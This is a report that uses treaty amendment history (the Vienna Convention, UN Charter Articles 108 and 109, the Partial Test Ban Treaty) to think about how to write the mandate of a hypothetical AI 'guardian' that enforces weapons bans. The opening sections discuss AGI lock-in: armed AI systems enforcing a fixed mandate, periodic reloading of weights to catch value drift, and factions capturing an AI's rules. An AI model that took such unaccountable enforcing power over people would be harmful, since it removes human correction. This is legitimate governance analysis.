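# Amendment procedures of arms-control and nonproliferation treaties as templates for the mandate of an AI guardian

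## What an AI guardian's mandate is, and how treaties are changed

An AI guardian is an AI system that has the power and the task of enforcing a set of limits, such as a ban on certain weapons, possibly for a very long time. Its mandate is the written rules that set out what it must enforce, how, and who may change them. Nobody has built such a system. The idea comes from a small literature on what advanced AI would make possible, which covers how to keep a mandate intact far more than how to change one. States have spent decades writing treaties that ban or restrict weapons, and most of these treaties include a clause on how to amend them. Some of these clauses worked, but several never did. Their record is about the closest thing to a test of how to write such a clause for a guardian.

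### Institutions that enforce a fixed set of rules

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue at length in *AGI and Lock-in* that a guardian is feasible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could store a detailed specification of a goal without loss and build an institution that pursues it competently for at least millions of years. The goals they have in mind include democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, whatever some group of humans would have wanted, and the enforcement of a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

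Part of the argument is that digital error correction keeps random faults out of the record, and that with copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy it. Another part is that human institutions change because their members die, switch sides, or want things the founders did not want, and an institution run by AI systems need have none of these problems. The stored specification could also be much richer than a text. Nobody can now ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology raises, but an AGI could spend a long time working through edge cases with an institution's founders and keep the answers. So a mandate might come with its own interpreter, which matters for amendment because much of what states do to keep old treaties current is interpretation.

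The philosopher William MacAskill describes how the founders might go about it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He starts from a hegemon, which could be one dominant country or company, an allied coalition or a world government, and supposes that it wants to preserve some constitution indefinitely. It would then do the following:

1. Align an AGI with the constitution, so that the system understands the document and has its enforcement as a goal.
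2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country outright. Or every military and police AI and robot might obey the constitution, prevent violations (including attempts to build disloyal machines) and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in several locations.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that the AIs that enforce the constitution still have their original goals after years of learning on the job.

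Only the reloading has no human precedent. MacAskill compares it to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

MacAskill's Forethought essay argues that two countries could do the same with a treaty, without a hegemon, if each could verify that all military and law-enforcement AIs and robots on both sides were aligned with the treaty. This verification would depend on future advances in interpretability, the science of reading a model's goals from its weights. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that parties with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then arm those systems to enforce it. A guardian of a weapons ban would probably begin as such a bargain among governments that do not trust each other, so a treaty is a better model for its mandate than a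 national constitution.

These claims concern what is feasible and do not forecast what will happen. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses only briefly whether anyone would want such an institution. It presents the preservation of information and the defence against outside disruption as solid, but the alignment of the AI systems and the prevention of drift in their values as less certain, since nobody has yet solved the alignment problem. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within present lifetimes will have effects this persistent, though in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he describes himself as "not very confident" that they will occur. The problem of amendment arises on time scales far shorter than a million years, since a guardian with a fifty-year term could easily outlast the technical assumptions in its mandate.

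### Endorsed sources of change

An institution can be stable against some sources of change and not others. For example, its values could be changeable only by certain people's decisions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good to build an institution that only a few "endorsed sources of change" can alter, such as moral reflection and democratic votes. They also warn against designs that block progress or lack flexibility, and they consider a stable institution with poorly chosen, inflexible values a possible existential risk.

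A mandate's amendment clause lists the endorsed sources of change. The guardian has to resist attempts at change from any other source, whether a coup, a forged instruction or a very persuasive argument. The clause can go wrong in two ways.

An amendment clause can freeze the rules. Suppose a mandate bans a list of pathogens, and twenty years later a laboratory makes a dangerous organism that is not on the list. If the clause requires the consent of a government that profits from the gap, the guardian goes on enforcing the old list. Freezing can also keep a useful medicine unavailable after the reason for prohibiting it has gone. In both cases, the frozen rule favours whoever benefited from the original version.

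The amendment clause can also let a faction capture the rules. If the faction gains control of the endorsed sources, it could exempt itself from the ban, turn the guardian's powers on its rivals, or rewrite the clause so that nobody can undo the damage. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a modest advantage might grow into a permanent one. Leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to make themselves secure for twenty more, and then for forty. At first they might only stay in office, and make particular laws permanent later. A loose amendment clause would give such leaders an easy way to start.

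A higher threshold for change protects against capture but makes freezing more likely. Some designs fail both ways. For example, a clause that gives a few named states a veto can freeze the rules for everyone while leaving those states, in effect, in control of the treaty. Drafters can also adjust things other than the threshold, such as which parts of the text need the harder procedure and whether a state that objects to a change must still comply with it.

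### How an amendment becomes law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for changing treaties. Most are defaults, which apply only where a treaty has no rule of its own.

A change begins with a proposal. Under Article 40 of the Convention, the proposal must go to all contracting states, meaning those that have consented to the treaty. Each has the right to take part in deciding what to do about it and in negotiating any new text. Individual treaties may set further requirements, such as a minimum number of governments that must ask for a conference before one meets.

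The next step is adoption, which settles the wording. By default, Article 9 requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting or, at an international conference, a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule. Negotiators can also work by consensus, which the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, gives as a standard method. Under consensus, a text passes without a vote if no state formally objects. A government that dislikes the text can stay silent and let it through, but every government taking part is a veto holder, a state whose refusal alone blocks the change.

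An adopted amendment is not yet binding. States must first ratify it, which means each formally consents internationally after doing whatever its domestic law requires, often holding a vote in parliament. This can take years. The government that voted for an amendment may lose office, its legislature may have other priorities, and a state that never liked the text can do nothing.

An amendment becomes binding when it enters into force. Treaties usually require a set number or proportion of ratifications for this, and if a treaty sets no rule, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the negotiating states. Entry into force can take years. Negotiators finished the Convention itself on 23 May 1969, but it entered into force on 27 January 1980, thirty days after the thirty-fifth ratification or accession.

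A treaty's depositary is the government, organisation or official that keeps the original text, receives the ratifications and tells the parties when enough have arrived. The UN Secretary-General does this for more than 500 treaties, according to the United Nations handbook. A depositary must act impartially, and it checks whether documents are in proper form. If a state disputes how the depositary has performed its functions, the depositary refers the question to the states or to the competent body of the organisation concerned. An AI guardian would need some equivalent, because someone has to tell it when its mandate has changed. Whoever fills that role would be an obvious target for anyone who wants to change the mandate improperly.

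The Vienna Convention treats silence as consent in some small matters. If a state attaches a reservation to its ratification (a statement that excludes or alters the effect of some provision for that state), other states are by default taken to accept it unless they object within twelve months. A depositary who finds a mistake in a text proposes a correction, sets a time limit, and makes the correction if nobody objects. Treaties can use the same device, called a silence procedure, for changes of substance. An opponent must then notice the proposal and object by the deadline, whereas under ordinary ratification it can win by doing nothing.

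A state may withdraw from a treaty on the terms the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 gives a state the right to leave only if the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one, and the state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawal affects amendment because a government that loses a vote may leave the treaty, and the majority has to consider that risk before forcing a vote.

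### Articles 39 to 41: who has to follow a change

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention sets the basic rule that the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Under the more consequential default in Article 40, paragraph 4, an amendment does not bind an existing party that does not accept it.

Suppose that states A, B and C have a treaty that bans ten chemicals. They negotiate an amendment to add an eleventh, which A and B accept and C does not. A and B are now bound to each other by the ban on all eleven. The original list of ten still applies between C and each of the others, because C has agreed only to that list. If state D joins later and expresses no other intention, it counts as a party to the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B, and to the unamended treaty in its dealings with C.

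This patchwork is tolerable for many subjects, but it may defeat the purpose of a weapons ban, since A and B can lose their reason for giving up the eleventh chemical if C is still free to make it. An enforcer would also have to keep track of which list applies to whom.

Article 41 covers the narrower case of two or more parties changing a treaty only between themselves. They may do this if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for it nor prohibits it, they may still do it, as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and obligations or alter a provision in a way incompatible with carrying out the treaty's object and purpose. International lawyers call this modification and reserve "amendment" for changes meant for all the parties. *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, a chapter in a commentary on the Convention, describes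 the distinction as clear in theory and difficult to handle in practice.

The drafters of a treaty can replace these defaults with a clause that lets a majority bind everyone. In multilateral environmental agreements, the one field with a large survey, they have mostly not wanted to. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) collected 491 amendment procedures from 691 such agreements and found 52 different combinations of rules, which it sorted into four families ranging from "Hard Veto" to "Hard Majority". Amendment clauses have become more common over time, but not bolder. Most give every party a veto over the adoption of amendments. Clauses that loosen this control often let the minority opt out, which leaves members of the same treaty with different obligations. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, for example, began with twelve substances and added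 others by amendment. When the survey appeared, Australia had accepted none of twenty additions, India eight and China eleven.

Bélanger and Morin also found that treaties whose members are very unequal in power are less likely to contain an amendment clause, and that the clauses they do contain are more protective of each state's control. They take this as a sign that dominant states are reluctant to accept arrangements that others could amend without them. The finding is a correlation, and it comes from environmental agreements, not weapons treaties. Still, the strongest military powers would need to help write a guardian's mandate, so its members would be very unequal in power from the start.

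Formal amendment is still possible, and for some treaties it is frequent. Bélanger and Morin cite a count of 58 amendments to the 1974 convention on the safety of ships at sea.

### Change without amendment

The parties to a treaty can also change how it operates without changing its words. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning. They must also consider "subsequent practice", which is conduct in applying the treaty that shows the parties agree on how to read it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, says in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) that such practice can narrow or widen the range of possible readings, and that it carries more weight when it is clear, specific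 and repeated.

Not every party has to take an active part, because silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A decision by a conference of the parties can also count, even if it passed by consensus, as long as it expresses agreement in substance about what the treaty means. The parties to several weapons treaties hold periodic review conferences, which can therefore record such an agreement even though they cannot change the text.

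Parties can reinterpret a treaty only so far, and the limit is unclear. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who act in this way mean to interpret their treaty, not amend it, and notes that states have not generally recognised a power to amend by practice. An agreement merely not to apply the treaty for a while does not count as an interpretation either. Governments disagree about when an interpretation becomes an amendment, and their positions usually depend on whether they favour the result.

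Because the rules can change in many ways outside the amendment clause, counting successful amendments is a poor way to measure whether a treaty kept up with events. A better measure is real updating, meaning a change in how the rules operate, made in response to changed circumstances, whether or not the text changed. For example, a shared decision to treat a new technique as covered by an old ban is real updating if it affects what states may do. The term excludes amendments that a conference adopted but too few states ratified. It also excludes simple disregard of a rule, which is decay even if every state takes part. Identifying real updating takes judgement. A ratified amendment has a date and a list of signatures, but a change in shared understanding may be recorded only in a paragraph of a conference report, and it can be hard to show that any state behaved differently afterwards.

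### Questions for each treaty

The main evidence comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with the UN Charter and several nuclear agreements for comparison. Their clauses look very different, so this report compares them by asking the same six questions of each.

1. Who may propose a change, and can anyone keep the proposal from reaching a decision?
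2. Who must agree? The answer has to cover ratification as well as the vote, and it has to identify any veto holder.
3. Does silence count as consent, or does it count as refusal?
4. Does a change bind the states that opposed it? If it does, a majority could use it for capture. If it does not, the rules may split.
5. What lies outside the procedure? Some provisions may be beyond amendment, or open to an easier method, and some questions may go to interpretation instead.
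6. What did states do when somebody blocked the procedure? They may have given up, left, found a way around the clause, or written a separate agreement among the willing, and a clause that looks dead on paper can sit inside a treaty that changed a good deal.

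## The UN Charter: Article 108 and the veto of the permanent members

The United Nations Charter (1945) set up something closer to a guardian than any weapons treaty has. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and its decisions bind every member state. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanently hold five of its fifteen seats, and each can veto the Council's decisions and any amendment to the Charter. Since 1945 UN members have managed to amend only numbers in the text, such as how many states sit on the Council. The organisation has changed far more than the text, mostly through processes the Charter does not mention.

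### What Article 108 requires

An amendment under Article 108 (United Nations, *Chapter XVIII*) starts in the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and none has a veto. To be adopted, it needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members, or 129 of 193.

Both the wording of Article 108 and past practice indicate that an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all UN members. The Assembly had 113 members when it adopted the first amendments in 1963, and the Yale legal scholar Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, gives the number of votes required as 76, two thirds of the whole membership. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no, and 65 states are enough to stop an amendment today. Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN Treaty Section, assumes instead that the two thirds refers only to members present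 and voting, in *UN Charter*, a September 2024 report by the news agency IPS.

Two thirds of the members, again 129 states, must then ratify the amendment, including all five permanent members. If France alone has not ratified, the amendment does not take effect, even with 192 ratifications. Article 108 sets no deadline, so a permanent member can block an amendment indefinitely by taking no action. In the United States, ratification needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 are present, 34 can hold up the amendment.

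Once enough states have ratified, the amendment binds every member, including those that opposed it. This reverses the Vienna Convention's default, under which an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Portugal and South Africa abstained in 1963 on the enlargement of the Security Council to fifteen members and have never ratified it, but it binds them too. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the Charter, recorded its view that a member could leave if an amendment changed its rights and obligations in a way it could not accept.

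Article 108 sets the same requirements for large and small changes. Changing a number in the Charter takes the same votes and ratifications as abolishing the veto would.

### The review conference that never met

Article 109 provides for a General Conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly's members and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, so no permanent member can veto the meeting. Each state would have one vote, and the conference could recommend changes by a two-thirds majority. But those changes would take effect only after two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, had ratified them, so any permanent member could veto them.

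The article came out of the quarrel over the veto at San Francisco. According to Finkelstein's *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, most delegations there resented the permanent inferiority that the veto implied, and many feared that the five powers would dominate the organisation if they worked together. Some delegates suggested a compulsory revision, but they obtained only paragraph 3 of Article 109. If no review conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly plus any seven Council members could approve it.

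Foreign Policy In Focus, which favours a conference, describes this as a bargain in which delegates accepted the Charter on condition that it be reviewed within ten years. It cites John Foster Dulles, a US delegate, who later acknowledged that acceptance had depended on a provision for review. But the provision only guaranteed that a proposal for a conference would be put on the agenda and made it easier to approve by vote, without requiring that a conference be held.

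At the tenth session, in 1955, the Iraqi delegate Mr Al-Jamali recalled that most delegations at San Francisco had opposed the veto but gave way because the choice was "either the veto or no United Nations" (United Nations, 1955). He wanted a review urgently, but even he and his co-sponsors conceded in their resolution that the time was not right, and they proposed only a committee to consider when and where to hold it.

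The Danish delegate, Mr Andersen, opposed the plan on practical grounds. He said nobody had proposed an amendment under the ordinary procedure in ten years, so the difficulty of calling a conference could hardly be what was preventing reform. He also argued that the permanent members would never agree to abolish the veto. He attributed the disagreements that had paralysed the UN to conflicting interests, not to the Charter's wording, and expected a conference to make them worse.

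The Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference at an appropriate time, and appointed a committee of all the members to choose the date. The committee reported until 1967 without fixing one. Schwelb credits the French professor Emile Giraud with predicting this accurately in an article on the value of studying a revision of the Charter "qui probablement n'aura pas lieu" (which probably will not happen).

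Andersen's argument still seems the best explanation for the failure. A majority can convene a conference over a permanent member's objection, but it has little reason to if it expects that member to refuse ratification afterwards.

### The enlargement of 1963

The Security Council began with eleven members, six of whom the General Assembly elected for two-year terms. An informal agreement of 1946 divided those six seats among the regions, when most of Africa was still under colonial rule. African and Asian states made up 13 of the UN's 51 original members, but 61 of its 114 members by 1965. Because there were too few seats, the Assembly broke deadlocked elections five times between 1955 and 1963 by splitting a two-year term between two candidates, which the Charter does not provide for.

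Proposals to enlarge the Council came before the Assembly from 1956. The Soviet Union refused them for seven years because the Republic of China, whose government had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, still held China's permanent seat. The Soviet government would accept no amendment of any kind until the People's Republic in Beijing took the seat. The veto over amendments let Moscow hold up seats that other states wanted in order to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

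African and Asian governments forced a vote on enlarging the Security Council in late 1963. On 17 December the General Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15 and raise the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. A companion amendment enlarged the Economic and Social Council from 18 members to 27. Of the five permanent members, only the Republic of China voted for the larger Security Council, but all five had ratified the amendments by the end of August 1965.

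| Permanent member | Vote on the Security Council, 17 December 1963 | Ratification deposited |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February 1965 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June 1965 |
| Republic of China | For | 2 August 1965 |
| France | Against | 24 August 1965 |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

The Soviet reversal is the hardest to explain. The fullest American account of the amendments is *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the senators that Moscow had given no explanation, and guessed that it wanted the goodwill of the African and Asian states. Beijing's position probably mattered as well. The People's Republic had announced that it would not object to the enlargement even before it obtained the Chinese seat, so the Soviet Union was defending a point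 that its client had dropped. Albania, which Schwelb describes as mainland China's spokesman at the UN at the time, ratified two months before the Soviet Union did.

France had a motive of its own. The rapporteur of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee supported fairer geographical distribution, but he also hoped that a more representative Security Council would win back prestige from the General Assembly. Since 1950 the General Assembly had claimed a role in peace and security whenever a veto blocked the Council. France had a veto in the Council but only one vote in the General Assembly, so it stood to gain if these matters moved back to the Council.

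The British delegate had complained in 1963 that governments could not reasonably ratify an enlargement without knowing who would get the seats. The Assembly's resolution dealt with at least that objection by giving five of the ten elected seats to Africa and Asia, one to Eastern Europe, two to Latin America and two to Western Europe and other states. This distribution is in the resolution but not in the Charter, so the Assembly could change it later without any ratifications.

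The United States said it had abstained because agreement on the numbers came too suddenly for proper study. Rusk added that there had been no time to consult the Senate. The committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, replied that he had never heard of such deference to the Senate before. By 1965 the administration had calculated that the United States, Britain, France and the Republic of China would provide four votes, and two Western European and two Latin American members would bring the total to eight. It would then need only one African or Asian state to reach the new majority of nine. Defeating a resolution took seven votes, which it could get without any African or Asian state and without using its veto. Schwelb thought this optimistic because it assumed that Washington, London and Paris would agree, and the United States and France had just fallen out over the Dominican Republic.

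Rusk also told the committee that if the Council stayed at eleven seats, the UN's new members would not respect the gentlemen's agreement of 1946 and would compete for the existing seats. Refusing to ratify would therefore have hurt the United States and its friends more than ratifying. The amendment left the permanent seats and the veto unchanged, as both Rusk and President Johnson stressed to the Senate.

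The ratification dates in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* show that the amendments had the 76 ratifications they needed by 4 June 1965 but did not enter into force until 31 August, when the United States became the last permanent member to ratify. By then 95 states had ratified.

Four of the five permanent members declined to vote for a larger Security Council in the General Assembly, but ratified the change within twenty-one months. This is good evidence that a permanent member's vote in the Assembly does not settle whether it will later ratify an amendment. It is only weak evidence of whether the permanent members would ratify an amendment that went against their interests.

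### Whether China had ratified

Article 108 requires ratification by all five permanent members, but China's ratification of the amendments came from the Republic of China, a government that dozens of states did not recognise. In October 1965 the Soviet mission to the UN declared this ratification illegal, arguing that the "Chiang Kai-shek clique" had no right to act for China. Czechoslovakia and Hungary sent similar notes. If they were right, a permanent member had not ratified and the amendments were not in force.

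Schwelb (1966), in *The 1963/1965 Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations*, points out that the Soviet note never alleged that the amendments had failed. The Soviet Union noted that Beijing had no objection to them and took the matter no further. The Republic of China answered that the official record of entry into force was entirely valid, since otherwise the conditions of Article 108 would not have been met. This argument was more logical than the Soviet Union's, but everyone wanted the larger Council, so nobody pressed the point.

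The UN Secretary-General had already taken a position by counting the ratification, though the Charter did not explicitly authorize him to do so. It names the US government as depositary for the original ratifications but names no depositary for amendments. The United Nations' *Articles 110 and 111* records that in April 1964 he told the members he would receive ratifications of amendments, relying on precedents in which he had performed similar functions.

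Diplomats could leave the contradiction unresolved because the new Council worked anyway. An AI guardian that applied Article 108 literally would have had to decide which government represented China before it could determine how many members the Security Council had.

### The corrections of 1965 and 1971

The drafters of the 1963 amendments overlooked Article 109. Its first paragraph still required the votes of any seven members of the Security Council to call a review conference, although every other Council decision now took nine. In December 1965 the Assembly adopted an amendment that replaced "seven" with "nine". The change was uncontroversial, but it did not enter into force until 12 June 1968.

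The permanent members did not cause most of that delay. According to the United Nations (1966) file on the amendment, France was the last of the five to ratify, in October 1967. The amendment by then needed 83 ratifications and received the last of them eight months later, from Botswana. Even without opposition, ratification by two thirds of member states is slow, because most governments have no particular reason to hurry.

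Paragraph 3 of Article 109 still refers to a vote of any seven members of the Security Council. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* explains that members left the paragraph unchanged because the General Assembly and the Security Council had already acted on it in 1955.

In December 1971 the Assembly adopted a second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council, from 27 members to 54. According to the United Nations list of ratifications, the People's Republic of China ratified the amendment on 15 September 1972, less than a year after it took over the Chinese seat. France and the Soviet Union ratified on the same day in June 1973, and Britain followed later that month. The United States was again the last of the five to ratify, on 24 September 1973. The amendment entered into force that day, and no Charter amendment has passed since.

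### Why nothing has passed since 1973

The need for a larger Security Council is at least as great as it was in 1963. The Council had one seat for about every ten UN members then, and has one for about every thirteen now. Amendment requires no larger a share of the membership than it did then, and members met the thresholds three times in ten years during the Cold War.

Reformers' demands have changed. All the successful amendments added elected seats or adjusted a voting number, and left the veto and the five permanent seats untouched. Current proposals mostly concern new permanent members, and many states other than the five object strongly. IPS lists twelve states in Uniting for Consensus, a group that includes Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea and opposes any new permanent seats. African governments want permanent seats with a veto for as long as any other state has one. The 54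 African states and the twelve would together make 66, one more than it takes to stop an amendment in the Assembly. A proposal that both groups opposed would therefore fail there without any permanent member having to block it.

Stephen Zunes, a political scientist quoted by IPS, says reform proposals usually fail because the five permanent members do not want to lose their advantages. But he saw some chance for the plan the United States announced in September 2024, which would have given Africa two permanent seats and small island states one elected seat. The United States already supported permanent seats for India, Japan and Germany. None of the new permanent members would have had a veto. The US ambassador said her government was ready to negotiate a text, but it left office four months later, and the plan has not become an amendment.

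The other effort is to revive Article 109. The Stimson Center (2026) traces it to a meeting of civil society organisations in Nairobi in 2024, a few months before world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international institutions. The Article 109 Coalition, which came out of that meeting and formally launched in 2025, campaigns for the general conference that never met. *Reviving Article 109* (Sharei, World Federalist Movement, 2026) presents the dormant provision as a legal way out of the Council's paralysis.

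The campaign's legal premise is sound, since 129 states and nine Council members could call a conference over the objections of all five permanent members. But an amendment limiting the veto would need each permanent member to ratify the loss of its own privilege, and nothing in the Charter's history suggests that one would. Supporters can point to 1965, when governments that had withheld their votes ratified after all, but those governments were ratifying extra elected seats.

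### How the Charter changed without amendment

The most important change to the veto came through practice. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members" for any Council decision that is not procedural. Read literally, this requires all five to vote yes. But from its early years, the Council treated a resolution as adopted even if a permanent member abstained. In 1955 Al-Jamali was still complaining that nobody knew whether an abstention was a veto, citing the vote on admitting Israel, in which one permanent member had abstained.

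The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 Namibia opinion that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not block a Security Council resolution. South Africa had argued that a resolution on Namibia was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this because the Council's members, and the permanent ones in particular, had long and consistently treated voluntary abstention as no obstacle, and UN members in general had accepted the practice. It also noted that the practice had continued unchanged after the 1965 amendment. That amendment changed "seven" to "nine" in the sentence that requires the permanent members' concurring votes, but left the wording of that requirement as it was.

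The practice was easy to accept because a permanent member could still block any resolution by voting no, and could now also let one through without endorsing it. Since the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen, the practice has also meant that the ten elected members can in principle pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstain, because only nine votes are needed. The six elected members of the earlier Council could not reach the required seven votes by themselves.

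Peacekeeping, which the Charter never mentions, was a larger and more contested innovation. The General Assembly sent the first armed peacekeeping force to Suez in 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed action in the Security Council. It relied on the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council. A 2019 report for the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, classes that resolution as an expansion of the Assembly's competence. In 1965, Rusk told the Senate about missions in Gaza, the Congo and Cyprus, among other places.

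The Soviet Union refused to pay for the peacekeeping forces in Suez and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were legitimate expenses of the organisation, but the two states still would not pay, and the dispute paralysed the General Assembly's 1964 session. The United States eventually gave up trying to take away the votes of states in arrears. Peacekeeping, which had begun as a way round the veto, survived, but the permanent members largely got their way on who controls it. The Security Council, where the veto applies, has authorised almost every mission since.

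Article 23 still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members, although the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation now hold those seats. In October 1971 the General Assembly voted to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its seat on the Council, and no state formally objected. The United Nations now lists the Soviet Union's 1965 ratification under the Russian Federation.

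Governments had good reason not to insist on the Charter's text. If the Soviet seat had lapsed, Article 108 would have required ratification by a state that no longer existed, so nobody could have amended the Charter to fix the problem.

### The enemy-state clauses

Practice can replace a rule in the Charter without removing its words. Under Article 107, nothing in the Charter rules out action against a state that was an enemy of any signatory in the Second World War, if the governments responsible for that action take or authorise it as a result of the war. Article 53 exempts certain measures against such states from Security Council approval, and Article 77 also mentions enemy states. The clauses targeted countries like Germany and Japan, which have belonged to the UN for decades.

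In 1995 the General Assembly recognised, with no votes against, that the Charter's "enemy state" clauses had become obsolete, and declared its intention to delete them. World leaders again resolved to delete them at the 2005 UN summit. The clauses remain because no government has thought their deletion worth a separate campaign for 129 ratifications, and members have preferred to leave it for a larger reform that has not happened.

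An obsolete clause can still cause trouble while it remains in the text. In November 2025, during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan, the Chinese embassy in Tokyo cited the enemy-state clauses, and Japan's foreign ministry had to reply that they were obsolete. Diplomats and lawyers know about the 1995 resolution and read the Charter accordingly. A guardian with only the text of its mandate would read such a clause as a permission, even if the drafters no longer meant to give it.

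### The case for the veto and the case against it

The main defence of the veto is that the great powers would not have joined, or stayed, without it. Al-Jamali, who disliked the veto, described the choice at San Francisco the same way. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Germany, Japan and Italy all withdrew from it. No permanent member has left the UN. The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council in 1950, which allowed the Council to act in Korea, but then came back to use its veto. Defenders add that a Council able to order action against a nuclear power over its objection might start the kind of war it exists to prevent. President Johnson told the Senate in 1965 that the veto was wise and realistic, even though permanent members had seriously abused it.

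Critics answer that the veto exempts the most dangerous states from the rules. Foreign Policy In Focus accuses two permanent members of using it to shield themselves and their allies from the consequences of illegal wars. Others doubt that the choice in 1945 was as stark as the great powers made it look. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) traces the drafts leading up to the conference and finds extensive debate over whether there should be a veto, what it should cover and which states should have it. On this view, the negotiators could have reached a different result. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe a UN without the veto.

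Most arguments for the veto concern the Council's decisions. A government that fears the Council could order troops sent against it has a strong reason to want a veto over such orders, but a weaker reason to want one over amendments that change the number of elected seats or delete the enemy-state clauses. Article 108 gives the five permanent members a veto over all Charter amendments, including any that would remove the veto itself. One permanent member could therefore keep the bargain of 1945 in force even if every other state concluded that it no longer served its purpose.

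## The test-ban and non-proliferation treaties: amendment clauses that were never used successfully

Two of the main nuclear treaties, like the UN Charter, give certain states a veto over amendments, and neither treaty has been amended. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 gives a veto to three states. A third of its parties once forced a conference on an amendment, but two of the three veto holders rejected the amendment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives a veto to more than thirty states, and apparently nobody has tried to amend it.

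### Three vetoes in the Partial Test Ban Treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. This exception came from a dispute about inspection, which *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces through years of talks. In 1958 experts from eight countries agreed on a detection network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, but it would have missed underground explosions below five kilotons. New American data then suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that a state could muffle one by firing it in a large cavity.

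The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union worried that they would gather intelligence. By August 1962 the United States had cut its demand from twenty visits a year to twelve, but the two sides still had not agreed. The United States and Britain then proposed two drafts: a complete ban with inspections, and a partial ban that left out underground tests and needed no international verification. The three governments signed a partial ban a year later.

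The treaty moved nuclear testing underground more than it reduced it. According to a United Nations paper written before the 1995 NPT conference, there had been some 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, only 579 of them before the 1963 treaty. The three nuclear powers that had joined did stop testing in the prohibited environments. The obvious amendment for anyone who wanted a complete ban was to add the word "underground".

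Under Article II of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, any party may propose an amendment by sending the text to the depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, now Russia), which circulate it. If a third of the parties ask for a conference, the depositaries must convene one. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including the same three governments, which the treaty calls the Original Parties. Once a majority that again includes those three has ratified the amendment, it binds every party, even those that opposed it.

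A third of the parties can therefore force a debate on a proposal that any one of the three governments can then veto. Dean Rusk told the Senate in 1963 that the three could do without a conference if they agreed on an amendment. The Egyptian diplomat Shaker (2016), in a history of the NPT first published in 1980, takes this to mean only that the parties need not meet, and says a majority of them must still approve the amendment.

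### The conference of January 1991

Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, saw that the first half of Article II could be used to force a conference. According to Peace Magazine, it worked on the idea for four years and recruited six non-nuclear governments to lead: Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia. Mexico's Alfonso García Robles, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, ran the diplomatic effort. In March 1989, requests from Tanzania and Papua New Guinea took the total past one third of the treaty's parties and made the conference mandatory.

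Article II does not set a date for the conference, so the depositaries chose it. Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, shows that they announced on 2 November 1989 that the conference would meet in January 1991. The parties waited 22 months for a conference they were entitled to. Two of the three depositary governments opposed the amendment, but it is unclear whether they delayed on purpose.

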